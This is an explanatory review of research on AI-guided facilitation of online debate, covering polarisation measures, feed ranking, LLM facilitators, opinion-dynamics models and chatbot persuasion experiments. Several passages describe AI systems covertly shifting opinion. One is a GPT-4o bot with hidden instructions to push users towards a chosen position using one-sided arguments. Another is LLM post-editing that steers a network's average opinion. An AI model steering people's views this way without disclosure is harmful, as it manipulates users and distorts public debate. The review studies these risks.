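# Machine-guided facilitation of online debate: whether it reduces polarisation, and the risks of algorithmic moderation of opinion

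## What is being measured and what the machines do

Machine-guided facilitation of online debate is the use of software to shape how people argue online, usually in the hope that they will argue better. The software may choose which comments appear first, remove abusive ones, ask participants questions, or draft a statement that both sides could agree to. Websites have long automated the first two tasks. The other two became practical on a large scale with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write, classify and converse. Much of the interest in these tools comes from worry about political polarisation, a term with two meanings.

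### Two kinds of polarisation

Issue polarisation is how far apart or how extreme people's positions are on a policy question. Affective polarisation is dislike of the people on the other political side, rather than disagreement with their views.

Disagreement on issues and dislike of the other side can change independently. Suppose a town disagrees over a carbon tax. If the party that opposed the tax comes to accept a small one, its voters may follow, narrowing the disagreement even though the two camps still despise each other. Or two neighbours from opposite camps might run a youth football team together for a season and come to think better of each other's party without changing their views on the tax. Research on real users has found something like the first pattern. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues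 that switched people on X between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The results for political opinions were mixed, and affective polarisation did not change. A claim that a tool "reduces polarisation" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which kind.

### Thermometers, spreads and fair tests

The usual measure of affective polarisation is the feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate their feelings towards a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the American National Election Studies (ANES), the main source of long-run data, 50 means neither particularly warm nor cold. The average rating of the opposite party in ANES live interviews was 48 in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024, according to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025). Researchers often track the gap between this rating and the one people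 give their own party. Ratings of people's own party have been fairly stable since the mid-1970s, so the gap has widened mostly because people have grown colder towards the other party.

The scale has known faults. People who fill in the survey alone rate the other party some 6 to 8 points lower than people who talk to an interviewer, presumably because they feel less need to be polite. The ANES once asked about "Democrats" and now asks about "the Democratic Party", which may make people think more of party leaders and activists than of ordinary supporters. Good Authority also warns against treating a low rating as hatred, and adds that cooler feelings are partly rational when the parties have moved apart, which bears on whether polarisation is harmful. Changes in how the ANES conducts its interviews have artificially raised the series, according to *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling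 Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (2023), but the growth in dislike of the other party is real.

Many studies report their results in standard deviations instead of points. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and it lets readers compare studies that used different questionnaires. The American gap had a standard deviation of 26.7 points in 1978, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be a bit under 3 points. This conversion is rough, as a result from Stray and colleagues shows. They report it as 0.027 standard deviations on an index of affective polarisation and about 1.5 points on the thermometer gap, but the 1978 figure would turn 0.027 into only 0.7 points. Their index also includes a question about being friends with people from the other party, and a 2024 sample need not have the same spread as one from 1978.

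Random assignment means letting chance decide who gets the tool, so that the two groups are otherwise alike on average. This matters because people who volunteer for a civility tool are probably more civil to begin with. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, people installed a browser extension and were randomly assigned to see either the ordinary feed or one of five altered ones. Of the 17,095 who installed it, the analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey.

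Preregistration means writing down the outcomes and the analysis before seeing the results. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes, three of which changed. If none of the ten had really changed and all were independent, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would pass the usual one-in-twenty test of statistical significance. A team that had not preregistered could publish that one and leave out the rest.

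### How large is a large effect?

Two numbers serve as benchmarks. One is the rate at which American polarisation has grown. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024) put the gap between own-party and other-party ratings at 27.4 points in 1978 and 56.3 in 2020. A straight line through their 17 American surveys rises by 0.56 points a year, which other researchers round to 0.6. The line is only a summary, and the two end points alone would give nearly 0.7. Of the twelve countries in the study, the United States had the largest increase. Polarisation fell in six, including Britain, Sweden and Germany, so the American rate is not a suitable benchmark for them.

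*Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies that tried to reduce hostility. The treatments ranged from correcting false beliefs about the other party to encouraging conversations with opponents. The average effect was a shift of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale.

Taken at face value, that would undo roughly nine years of drift, but the effect does not last. Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) reports that three quarters of it is gone after one week and nearly all of it after two. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood then ran two new experiments to strengthen or prolong the effect. In one, they gave 3,500 people several treatments at once, and in the other, with more than 5,000 people, they repeated the treatment as a "booster shot". Neither produced a substantially larger or longer-lasting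 change. Dartmouth also compares the average effect with a 7 per cent rise in animosity between the elections of 2016 and 2020. If that means seven points on the scale, animosity has recently grown about three times as fast as its long-run trend, and the same treatment would offset far fewer years of it.

The size of an effect should be considered alongside how long it lasts. Most of the 77 treatments were one-off encounters, whereas a platform can keep a changed algorithm running for everyone indefinitely, so Stray and colleagues argue that their own 1.5-point effect is more important than it looks. They estimate that it reverses about two and a half years of drift. The two results also differ in what they measure. The 5.4 points measure a change in feelings towards the other party, while the 1.5 points measure a change in the gap between feelings towards the two parties, which narrowed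 in the trial partly because people cooled towards their own side.

The meta-analysis still rates real dialogue as the most effective tool, but describes it as hard to scale. Machines could make it easier to scale if they can do any of the work of a good chairperson.

### Four jobs on one comment thread

In an imagined comment thread under a news article about a proposed nuclear power station, Moira writes that another accident is only a matter of time. Tom replies that she is a hysteric who would rather burn coal. Thirty people side with one or the other. Far down the page, a retired engineer explains who would have to pay for dismantling the plant, and nobody answers.

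Ranking is choosing which posts a user sees and in what order. If the site sorts comments by number of replies, Tom's insult goes to the top because it drew the most. Stray and colleagues describe the same tendency on social media, where feeds favour whatever their operators expect people to click on, watch or answer. Bridging rules, which favour content that people who usually disagree both rate well, could lift the engineer's comment instead. Every comment stays on the site under any of these rules, but someone who reads the page for half a minute will get a quite different idea of what the town thinks depending on which rule is used.

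Moderation is removing, hiding, demoting or labelling what people have posted. Here a classifier scores Tom's reply as a personal attack, and the site hides it. Pushing the reply down the page as a penalty would also be moderation, even though ranking uses the same mechanism. Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, has scored comments this way for publishers and platforms for years. It will close at the end of December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hiding the insult spares Moira some abuse, but it doesn't address her worry about accidents, and it gives Tom a grievance against the site as well.

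Facilitation means helping a conversation along without removing anything, by summarising, asking questions, suggesting wording or adding missing arguments. In the thread, the facilitator posts a message under Tom's reply, noting that Moira is talking about safety and Tom about emissions, asking each what they would want built if the plant were cancelled, and pointing both to the engineer. Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, make the same distinction between moderation and facilitation, but note that many writers use the words interchangeably. They list gentler methods that human facilitators try before any threat or punishment, including welcoming newcomers, summing up, evening out who gets to speak and helping people improve their points.

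Working LLM facilitators already exist. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* is a research project that pairs people who disagree for live text conversations. An LLM posts only when it detects triggers such as signs of frustration, a one-sided claim, or two people restating themselves without engaging. It must then wait for at least eight more messages from the participants before posting again. A second LLM detects when someone is dominating the exchange and invites the quieter person to contribute. The live study is still running. In an earlier survey by the researchers, people rated the facilitator as less warm and less competent when its messages were labelled as AI, although only the label differed.

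Knowing when not to intervene may be the hard part of facilitation. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) gave six-comment excerpts from real discussions to ten human experts and six open-source LLMs, and asked whether a facilitator should step in. The experts generally preferred not to intervene, while the LLMs recommended intervention far more often. This does not necessarily mean the LLMs were wrong, because researchers have not agreed on how to define the right moment. Some define it as the point where a discussion would otherwise escalate, others as the point where a professional would have spoken, and others as the point where onlookers agree that help is needed. Still, a machine that interrupts discussions that are going well will annoy the people in them.

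An AI mediator goes a step further by drafting statements meant to express what a divided group has in common. It would ask everyone in the thread for their view of the power station, then draft something like "no plant without an independent inspector and a dismantling fund paid in advance", which Moira could sign while still opposing the plant. It would then return the draft to the group for criticism and approval.

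The word also has an older sense, in which a mediator helps people in a dispute reach a settlement. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested machines in that role by giving disputants an AI mediator, a novice human one or none. Compared with the novices, who set a low standard, the AI was better at reducing negative emotion and suggested trade-offs more often. There was only marginal evidence that it also helped people find better deals for both sides.

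Another kind of tool, the depolarising chatbot, works outside the thread. It is a language model instructed to talk a single user towards more moderate views or warmer feelings towards opponents. It would speak to Tom privately and never address Moira.

### The idea of a debate facilitator

*Facilitating on-line opinion dynamics by mining expressions of causation* (Willaert, Banisch and colleagues, 2019) is an early and unusually candid account of what it would mean to give a machine the facilitator's job, and it predates the current chatbots. The researchers first built what they called an observatory, software for looking at a debate from the outside. They collected articles from the climate change pages of *The Guardian*, dated from 2009 to April 2019, with up to 200 reader comments on each. They then asked what would follow if the software began to intervene in the debate.

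Their premise was that people's claims about cause and effect are a good clue to what they believe. It came from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who pioneered the mapping of decision makers' beliefs as networks of causes and effects. The software looks for a short list of expressions, such as "cause", "because", "due to" and "lead to", and extracts the phrases that name the cause and the effect. From "global warming causes rises in sea levels" it keeps "global warming" and "rises in sea levels". The user decides whether to map causes or effects. The software then groups the chosen phrases by commenter, keeps only the nouns, adjectives and verbs, and reduces those to their dictionary forms. Finally, it draws a network in which each phrase is a point and a line joins any two phrases that share words. The more words they share, the more weight the line has.

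The resulting map as a whole shows what a debate is about. One cluster of causes concerned people and countries, another concerned carbon dioxide emissions, and a cluster on energy sources lay between them. In more detail, the software could show all the effects that commenters attributed to nuclear power, from deaths and pollution to lower emissions.

Willaert and colleagues moved towards facilitation by mapping two of the most active commenters together, one in red and one in blue, with shared points in green. The two shared very general words such as "climate", "change" and "science". Only the red commenter used words like "government", "nation" and "industry", and only the blue one used words like "feedback", "trend" and "variability". A facilitator might therefore invite the blue commenter into the discussion of industry and government, or offer explanations when the talk turned technical.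 This was a thought experiment, and neither commenter received an invitation. The researchers had chosen them for how much they wrote, not because they had ever spoken to each other.

The map is also a cruder guide to belief than it looks. Much of what people think about causes never appears in a sentence with "because", so even a very active commenter provides rather little data. A filter that keeps only nouns, adjectives and verbs also removes the word "not", so someone who writes that nuclear power leads to lower emissions could be placed at the same point as someone who writes that it does not. The researchers acknowledge that reliable use would need finer detection of how people evaluate the things they mention.

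Willaert, Van Eecke and colleagues (2021) built a working reading aid on 12,265 *Guardian* articles, described in *An Opinion Facilitator for Online News Media*. A reader who clicks on a cause in one article gets other articles that attach different effects to it, and clicking on an effect brings up articles that give different causes. The researchers call this "soft" facilitation because the reader does all the judging. In their worked example, a reader types that solar activity caused the warming of the twentieth century. The software mislabels the warming as the cause and the sun as the effect, but it still finds articles that rebut the claim. The example also makes "soft" facilitation look less neutral than it sounds, because the reader sees only what the *Guardian* has published, and a different archive could have supported the claim. The researchers left the question of whether the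 tool changes anyone's opinion to later research.

Willaert and colleagues gave two warnings in their 2019 paper. The first was that tools that steer debates can become "manipulative and dangerous instruments in the hands of certain interest groups". As a remedy, they proposed openness about the purpose of any such tool and about its biases at every stage, from collecting data to publishing results. This would help outsiders notice when a tool served an interest group, but it would not stop the owner of a newspaper or platform from building one that did.

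The other warning is less obvious and applies even to a well-intentioned facilitator. If the red and the blue commenter already lean the same way on climate policy, one for political reasons and the other for scientific ones, introducing them gives each new arguments for what they already believed. Both may become more certain. Formal models of argument exchange predict that if a site does this for thousands of pairs, the public as a whole can end up further apart. The observatory is good for finding people whose arguments differ, but it cannot yet be used to determine whether their opinions differ too, which a facilitator would need to know before introducing them.

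## What models of opinion change predict

The prediction that introducing like-minded commenters can polarise a public comes from the field of opinion dynamics. Researchers in this field represent each person's opinion as a number, set a rule for how an encounter changes it, and calculate how opinions would change over thousands of encounters. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, review the field and sort its models by the rule they assume and the pattern of opinions that results.

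In the earliest models, people moved towards the average opinion of those around them. Everyone eventually agrees in these models unless some group is entirely cut off from the rest, which led the psychologist Robert Abelson to ask in 1964 what assumptions would produce a community that splits. Later modellers found several answers, which have different implications for anyone designing a feed or a facilitator. The equations below cover only issue polarisation and have no term for disliking the other side.

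### Listening only within a tolerance

In a bounded-confidence model, people influence each other only if their opinions are already fairly close. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, added a simple version of a personalised feed to this model. Each of 500 simulated people has an opinion x between 0 and 1. When persons i and j meet, nothing happens if their opinions differ by more than a tolerance, ε. Otherwise each moves towards the other:

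new xᵢ = xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

The rule for j is the same with the roles reversed. The number μ sets how far they move, and Sîrbu and colleagues fixed it at 0.5, so both end up at the midpoint. With a tolerance of 0.3, two people at 0.4 and 0.6 both move to 0.5 when they meet, while two people at 0.2 and 0.8 stay where they are.

The feed sets the chance that person i meets person j. This chance is proportional to 1/d^γ, where d is the distance between their opinions and γ is the strength of the algorithmic bias. When γ is 0, i is equally likely to meet anyone. When γ is 1, i is four times as likely to meet someone whose opinion differs from theirs by 0.1 as someone whose opinion differs by 0.4. When γ is 1.6, i is about nine times as likely to do so.

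Without the bias, the number of large groups that form is roughly 1/(2ε), rounded down, so a tolerance of 0.35 brings everyone to a single opinion. With the bias, Sîrbu and colleagues found that a second group starts to appear once γ reaches 1.3. At a tolerance of 0.32, the population splits into two nearly equal groups by the time γ is 1.6. This happens because people at 0.2 and 0.8 cannot influence each other directly, and come together only if people in the middle meet both sides and draw them inwards. A biased feed makes those meetings rare, so each side settles on its own opinion. Once the two opinions are further apart than the tolerance, later meetings cannot bring them together.

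Populations that still reach agreement also take much longer to do so. At a tolerance of 0.4, the number of meetings needed grows roughly as exp(γ^3.4), so raising γ from 1 to 1.6 multiplies that number by about fifty. A real public may not have that much time. Populations split more easily if they are small or start with a gap in the middle of the opinion range.

This result is polarization only in a loose sense. Averaging cannot take anyone outside the range of opinions that people started with, so the groups end up separate but fairly moderate, and Starnini and colleagues class bounded confidence under fragmentation instead. The groups are also fragile. In *Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence*, Mäs and Flache (2013) gave people in a bounded-confidence model a 1 per cent chance of being influenced by someone outside their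 tolerance, and the groups eventually merged. On this account, a facilitator would only have to get people to hear a distant view now and then, provided that they move towards distant views when they hear them.

### Swapping arguments

Averaging has another odd consequence, which is that two people who already agree cannot change each other's minds. Mäs and Flache removed it by letting people exchange arguments instead of opinions. A person's opinion is the balance of the arguments they currently have in mind:

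opinion = (arguments for − arguments against) / (all arguments in mind)

The opinion score runs from −1 to +1. Suppose Moira, who opposes the nuclear power station, has two objections, accidents and waste, and one point in its favour, low emissions. Her opinion is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. A neighbour is also at −0.33, with the same point about emissions but different objections, the costs of building and dismantling the station. Each tells the other one objection. Both now have three arguments against and one for, which puts them at −0.5. They became more opposed because each learned a new argument, not because they were trying to distance themselves from the other side.

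In the full model people also forget. They adopt a random argument from their partner and, if it is new to them, drop their oldest one. This makes a single conversation less predictable, because someone who has mostly objections in mind is also most likely to forget an objection. The outcome depends on homophily, the tendency to talk to similar people, whose strength Mäs and Flache call h. In one run with very strong homophily, 100 simulated people all started at 0, each with five arguments for and five against, drawn at random from a pool of sixty. After 30,000 conversations almost all of them were at −1 or +1, in two camps of about equal size. Their opinions could no longer change, because the two camps never talked to each other and nobody within a camp knew a counter-argument.

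When homophily was weak, groups of 20 almost always reached consensus. Of the 500 runs at each setting, all did when h was below 3, and all but one did when h was 3. Occasional conversations with opponents were enough for consensus, because people carried the counter-arguments back to their own side.

Banisch and Olbrich (2018), in *An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment*, use a simpler rule that covers several issues at once. The attitude of person s to issue i is

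oₛ(i) = Σₖ aₛₖ·cₖᵢ

Here aₛₖ is 1 if the person believes fact k and 0 if not, and cₖᵢ, between −1 and 1, is how strongly that fact counts for or against the issue. If two people's attitudes are close enough, one copies the other's belief about a randomly chosen fact. In the main version of the model, everyone uses the same values of c, so the camps that form differ only in which facts they believe. A fact can also count towards more than one issue. The belief that emissions must fall quickly might count for nuclear power and against coal, so people who drift apart over one tend to drift apart over the other. This may explain why people's opinions on different political issues are correlated.

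Mäs and Flache tested argument exchange on 96 people in groups of eight. The question was where between two imaginary towns to build a leisure centre. Half of each group received two arguments for town A and one for town B, and the other half received the reverse. Everyone then had three exchanges by computer with people who leaned the same way, then four with people who leaned the other way. When participants could send arguments, the two sides moved apart during the first three exchanges and back together during the last four. When they could see only each other's opinions, the first three exchanges made no significant difference.

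This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but the experiment's design favoured it. People on the same side all started with the same counter-argument, so anything new they learned from each other supported their own side. Mäs and Flache also dropped six of their eighteen sessions because too many participants had not formed the intended starting opinions.

For a facilitator, the experiment suggests that introducing the red and the blue commenter is risky if they lean the same way, but that the damage can be reversed if each then meets opponents. Supplying arguments from both sides may not be safer, because people may find arguments for their existing view more persuasive. In *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, Banisch and Shamon (2022) found this bias in a survey experiment in which 1,078 volunteers in Germany rated seven arguments for and seven against one of six ways of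 generating electricity. When they added the bias to the argument model, it fitted the changes in attitude significantly better than a version without it.

A balanced set of arguments makes a person more moderate if the bias is below a critical strength, and more extreme if it is above. Banisch and Shamon estimate that the bias was below this value for gas and biomass but above it for coal, wind and solar power. In simulated groups, a weak bias helped people agree faster, while a strong one split them into lasting camps even when they had no preference for interacting with people like themselves. The fitted model therefore implies that a balanced reading list can make people more extreme, but the original analysis of the same survey reported no evidence that attitudes had become more extreme.

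### An AI between the speakers

So far the software has affected only who meets whom. An LLM that polishes posts or explains them to readers also affects what people hear. Having found that LLMs shift the opinion in posts they edit, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked what such shifts would add up to across a network. They started from the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people listen to others but never entirely let go of the opinion they began with, and placed an AI between speaker and listener:

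xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ·xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)·Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ·f(xⱼ(t))

Person i's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinion they started with and what they hear from others. The starting opinion gets weight λᵢ, called stubbornness, and the rest goes to what they hear. Wᵢⱼ is the share of i's attention that goes to person j, and each person's shares add up to 1. The function f describes how the AI changes an opinion as it passes from one person to another. Without AI, f(x) = x.

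For their mathematical analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues use a linear transformation:

f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

The AI has a neutral point, ν, which is the one opinion it passes on unchanged. It pulls every other opinion towards ν, and the smaller m is, the harder it pulls. Because m is below 1 and everyone is at least a little stubborn, opinions always settle into a single equilibrium. In matrix form it is

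x̃ = (I − mC)⁻¹[Λx(0) + (1 − m)ν(I − Λ)1]

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of everyone's stubbornness, I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones, and C is (I − Λ)W.

The average opinion is much easier to calculate if everyone is equally stubborn and the influence weights balance, meaning that each person's total influence on others equals others' total influence on them. Let 0 mean firmly against the power station and 1 firmly in favour. Suppose the average starts at 0.5, stubbornness is 0.2, m is 0.9 and ν is 0.7. The AI turns a post at 0.5 into one at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, a shift of 0.02.

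With balanced weights, the average opinion, a, follows the same rule as an individual:

new a = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9a + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.156 + 0.72a

Starting from 0.5, the average rises to 0.516, then 0.528, then 0.536. It stops changing when a = 0.156 + 0.72a, which is at about 0.557. The total shift is 0.057, almost three times the shift in one message. Without the AI, the average would have stayed at 0.5. The shift accumulates because people who have read altered posts write slightly different posts, and the AI alters those too.

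When the rule is multiplied out, each person gives a weight of 0.2 to their own starting opinion, 0.72 to other people's opinions and 0.08 to the AI's constant 0.7. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everybody and whose own opinion never changes. In the long run the weight on other people drops out, because they are all subject to the same pull. The final average is a weighted average of the starting average of 0.5 and the AI's 0.7, with weights in the ratio 0.2 to 0.08.

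In general, the long-run shift in the average is the one-message shift multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

which is 0.8/0.28, or 2.86, in the example. The result depends heavily on stubbornness. If λ were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the factor would be 0.63, and the public would move by less than a single message does.

The same numbers show how a tool could reduce polarisation while also steering opinion, which means shifting it through the tool's own influence and not through the arguments people bring. Suppose half the public starts at 0.3 and the other half at 0.7, and each half listens only to itself. Nobody moves without the AI. When it is added, the half at 0.7 stays there, because 0.7 is the neutral point, and the other half rises to 0.41. The gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.29. A researcher who measured only the gap would report a clear success, even though only one half moved, and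 it moved towards the AI's position.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on real networks from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter network has about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections. They replaced the linear f with a transformation estimated from actual edits by Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model. A fixed share of users ran every post through it, and the others never did. In the abortion example, the average user started out opposed and stayed opposed without the AI. The more users had the AI edit their posts, the further the average opinion moved towards support. In simulations where 60 per cent of users did so, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average shift from a single edit. It was largest when people were almost evenly divided at the start and the AI favoured the smaller side.

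The figure of 8.9 is the largest among the combinations Tsirtsis and colleagues tried, not a typical value. The networks and the edits were real, but the researchers had to invent the users' starting opinions and stubbornness. The simulated users never rejected an edit and had no source of political information besides the network.

### Who speaks and who gets followed

All of these models assume that people post what they think. Sarkar and Hadfield (2024), in *Rational Silence and False Polarization*, drop that assumption and hold opinions fixed. In their model, users choose whether to speak and how heatedly. They gain from heated talk on their own side and lose from heated talk on the other. People with strong views therefore speak up while moderates prefer to stay silent, so anyone who judges the public by its posts sees more polarisation than there is. Advocacy groups can make this worse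 by portraying opponents as more extreme than they are, and recommender systems can do so by sorting users into communities that see a skewed sample of opinion. If Sarkar and Hadfield are right, a facilitator could make a thread look much less polarised by getting quiet people to talk, without changing anyone's mind.

The best-known simulation with LLMs as users is also about attention. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small social network of 500 LLM users. Each had a persona, including age, income, religion and party, based on a real respondent to the American National Election Studies. GPT-4o-mini determined what each user posted and reposted and whom they followed. A user's timeline showed five posts from accounts they followed and five popular posts from accounts they did not.

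After 10,000 steps, about 92 per cent of follows were between users on the same political side. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers. Strong partisans attracted slightly more followers and reposts than others, with correlations of about 0.1. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, running each five times.

| Change | Following across party lines | Concentration of attention | Advantage of strong partisans |
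|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of popular ones | No improvement | Fell sharply: the top user had 56 followers, down from 203 | Grew |
| Fewer widely reposted posts | No measurable change | Fell somewhat | No measurable change |
| More posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| More posts that scored high for empathy and reasoning | Rose modestly | Rose slightly | Shrank substantially |
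| Hidden follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hidden biographies | Little change | Rose slightly | Little change |

The chronological feed, which researchers have also tested on real users, spread attention far more equally but increased the advantage of strong partisans. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when nothing else filters the feed. Favouring empathy and reasoning was the only change that clearly reduced partisans' advantage, and even then about 87% of follows stayed within one side. They call this a bridging algorithm, but it relied on Perspective API's scores for the text of a post, not on whether people on both sides rated the post well, so the result provides little evidence about bridging in that sense.

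Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie more in the basic design of social media, where reposts determine who becomes visible and so who gains followers, than in the ranking algorithm. The simulation supports this better for partisan sorting than for inequality. Partisan sorting persisted under every feed they tried, but much of the inequality disappeared when they removed the basic platform's recommendations of popular posts. They describe the six changes as upper limits on what a real platform could achieve, yet the four changes to ranking left half of every timeline untouched. They measured who followed and reposted whom, so the simulation does not show whether any change would alter people's opinions or their feelings about the other side.

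### What simulated users can show

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, compared simulated users with real ones. They gave 13,835 LLM users feeds of real posts from X, added posts from reliable news outlets to some of the feeds, and counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. Their benchmark was a field experiment in which Yu and colleagues increased the share of news in people's YouTube recommendations. For every extra percentage point of news in the recommendations, the share of news in what people watched rose by 1.36 points. The simulated users' engagement with news rose by 1.33 points when a small amount of news was added and by 1.11 points when twice as much was added.

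The match is less impressive than it looks, because users who clicked on posts at random would score exactly 1. The unadjusted effect sizes did not match, and one study counted videos watched while the other counted reactions to posts.

Ranking was a bigger problem. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed produced about seven times as much engagement with news as placing the same two posts at random. But in the unaltered feeds, 70 per cent of engagement went to the first three posts, whatever they were about. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas an LLM takes in the whole feed as one long text and may give too much weight to where a post appears in it. Li and colleagues warn that the size of the ranking effect may be partly an artefact, and they know of no comparable human study to check it against. This weakness matters because many proposals to reduce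 polarisation work by re-ranking feeds.

Such simulations are useful for narrowing down designs before an expensive trial, and for showing that a problem can arise without a supposed cause. They cannot establish how large an effect will be on people, or whether users would tolerate the new feed. Both simulations used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Larooij and Törnberg got similar results from two other models on the basic platform, but they tested the six changes with only one model. A newer model might imitate people more faithfully, but only a comparison with people could establish that.

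### Which assumptions researchers have checked

Apart from the leisure-centre experiment and the German survey, the checks on these models are mostly indirect. In a companion paper, *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments*, Banisch and Shamon (2022) compared the model's long-run distribution of opinions with the distributions in their survey. The match was close when peer influence and random outside information had about equal weight, and the strength of bias needed for this match was compatible with their estimate from individual changes in attitude. The original Friedkin-Johnsen model has a longer record of testing, and Tsirtsis and colleagues cite tests of it on small groups, book clubs and the negotiations for the Paris climate agreement. They have no such data for the version with an AI in the middle and call for a large user study. Sîrbu and colleagues estimated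 neither the tolerance nor the algorithmic bias from a real platform, so their model cannot be used to determine whether any actual feed is biased enough to split its users.

The least settled assumption is how people react to opponents. Many models include negative influence, in which hearing from someone with very different views pushes a person further away. If that is common, a feed that keeps the two sides apart may prevent polarisation, but if people mainly exchange arguments, the same feed causes it. Banisch and Shamon regard such conflicting predictions as a serious obstacle to basing policy on these models.

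The evidence for negative influence is mixed. Mäs and Flache reviewed the laboratory studies and found that many had detected none, and that some of the positive results had other explanations, such as a general drift in opinion over the week between two measurements. They saw no sign of it in their own experiment either, but their participants knew nothing about each other except an argument or a number, and so had little reason to dislike anyone. The result may therefore not apply to Tom and Moira, who have already exchanged insults. Mäs and Flache propose testing the two theories against each other by varying the order in which people meet. If argument exchange dominates, people should move apart while they talk to their own side and come together once they meet opponents. If negative influence dominates, the opposite should happen.

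## Experiments with one person talking to a chatbot

Human opponents differ in patience, knowledge and manners, which makes it hard to study how people react to an opponent. With a chatbot, a researcher can decide what the opponent argues and how politely. Since late 2024 several teams have used chatbots to try to moderate people's political views or warm their feelings towards those who disagree. The participants were mostly Americans paid to take surveys, and they usually talked to the bot alone. The results therefore mostly show how people answer a questionnaire after such a chat, and are much weaker evidence of how they would treat a human opponent.

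### A bot with a destination

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, ran the most direct of these experiments. In December 2024, 811 American adults rated their support for Ukraine on a seven-point scale, from stopping all aid (1) to giving whatever it takes to win (7). Walter excluded anyone who chose the middle option, keeping aid at its current level, and offered the rest a six-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For about half of them, the bot had hidden instructions to persuade them to choose the middle option and to present it clearly as the best one.

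The bot had a different list of arguments for each side. It could tell people who wanted less aid that America was not paying all that much, about 0.35 per cent of a year's GDP, and tell people who wanted more aid that America was already paying a lot, about $175 billion. Both figures had passed a fact-check. But participants would normally hear only the arguments against their own position, which is a good way to persuade them but leaves them poorly informed about the whole question.

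Of the people who talked to this bot, 32.8 per cent moved towards the middle, against 9.1 per cent of the comparison group. Most people in both groups did not move. The average distance from the midpoint (at most three steps) fell by 0.39 steps more than in the comparison group, and the gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 1.86 steps to 1.58. Walter puts the overall reduction in polarisation at about 20 percentage points. Some 70 per cent of the participants answered the question again about a month later, in what looked like an unrelated survey by someone else. Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann (2025) note in *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* that the effect was still there, although weaker.

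The comparison group also talked to a bot about Ukraine. Walter calls that bot neutral, but its instructions were to leave people with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance", and an earlier version of Walter's paper describes it as confirming people's views. The trial therefore compares a bot that pushed people towards moderate views with one that encouraged them to keep the views they had. Only 6.7 per cent of the second bot's users became more extreme, so there is little sign that it pushed people in that direction. However, some people change their answer when asked the same question twice, and a bot that reassures them may prevent changes that an ordinary conversation would have allowed. The difference between the groups is therefore probably somewhat larger than the effect of persuasion alone.

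In August 2025 Walter tested the same kind of bot on immigration with 838 people, comparing it with a page of text and with human persuaders. The persuaders were participants from the opposing side, who earned a dollar if their partner moved towards the middle. All three formats drew on the same ten arguments. The average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.24 steps after the text, 0.14 after the bot and 0.10 after the human, though the last change was too small to distinguish from no change. Walter found no significant differences between the formats when comparing them directly, although people enjoyed the chatbot most. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that interacting with an AI was not much more persuasive than reading one generic message.

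The bot also made more arguments than the human persuaders did, and the people who heard the most from it changed their views the least. Walter suggests that it argued too much. But it may equally have said more to those people because they remained unconvinced and it tried to answer every objection.

The immigration trial had no control group that answered the question twice without being given arguments in between, so the arguments may not have caused all of the change in answers.

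### Manners change feelings more than opinions

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments from early 2025, in which 1,035 Americans gave their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy on 11-point scales. Most of them then exchanged at least six messages with GPT-4o-mini, which argued against their most extreme view. The rest had a friendly conversation with it about firefighters.

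Compared with the firefighter group, people who heard counter-arguments ended up closer to the middle by just under 0.3 standard deviations, or about 0.3 steps. But judging by the published averages, the firefighter group also moved towards the middle, by more than a third of a step. This is to be expected when researchers select the issue on which each person gave their most extreme answer, because some of those answers are extreme partly by chance and the same people tend to answer more moderately the next time. The same effect could also have affected Walter's immigration trial, which left out everyone who started in the middle. Its before-and-after changes were small enough for this to matter.

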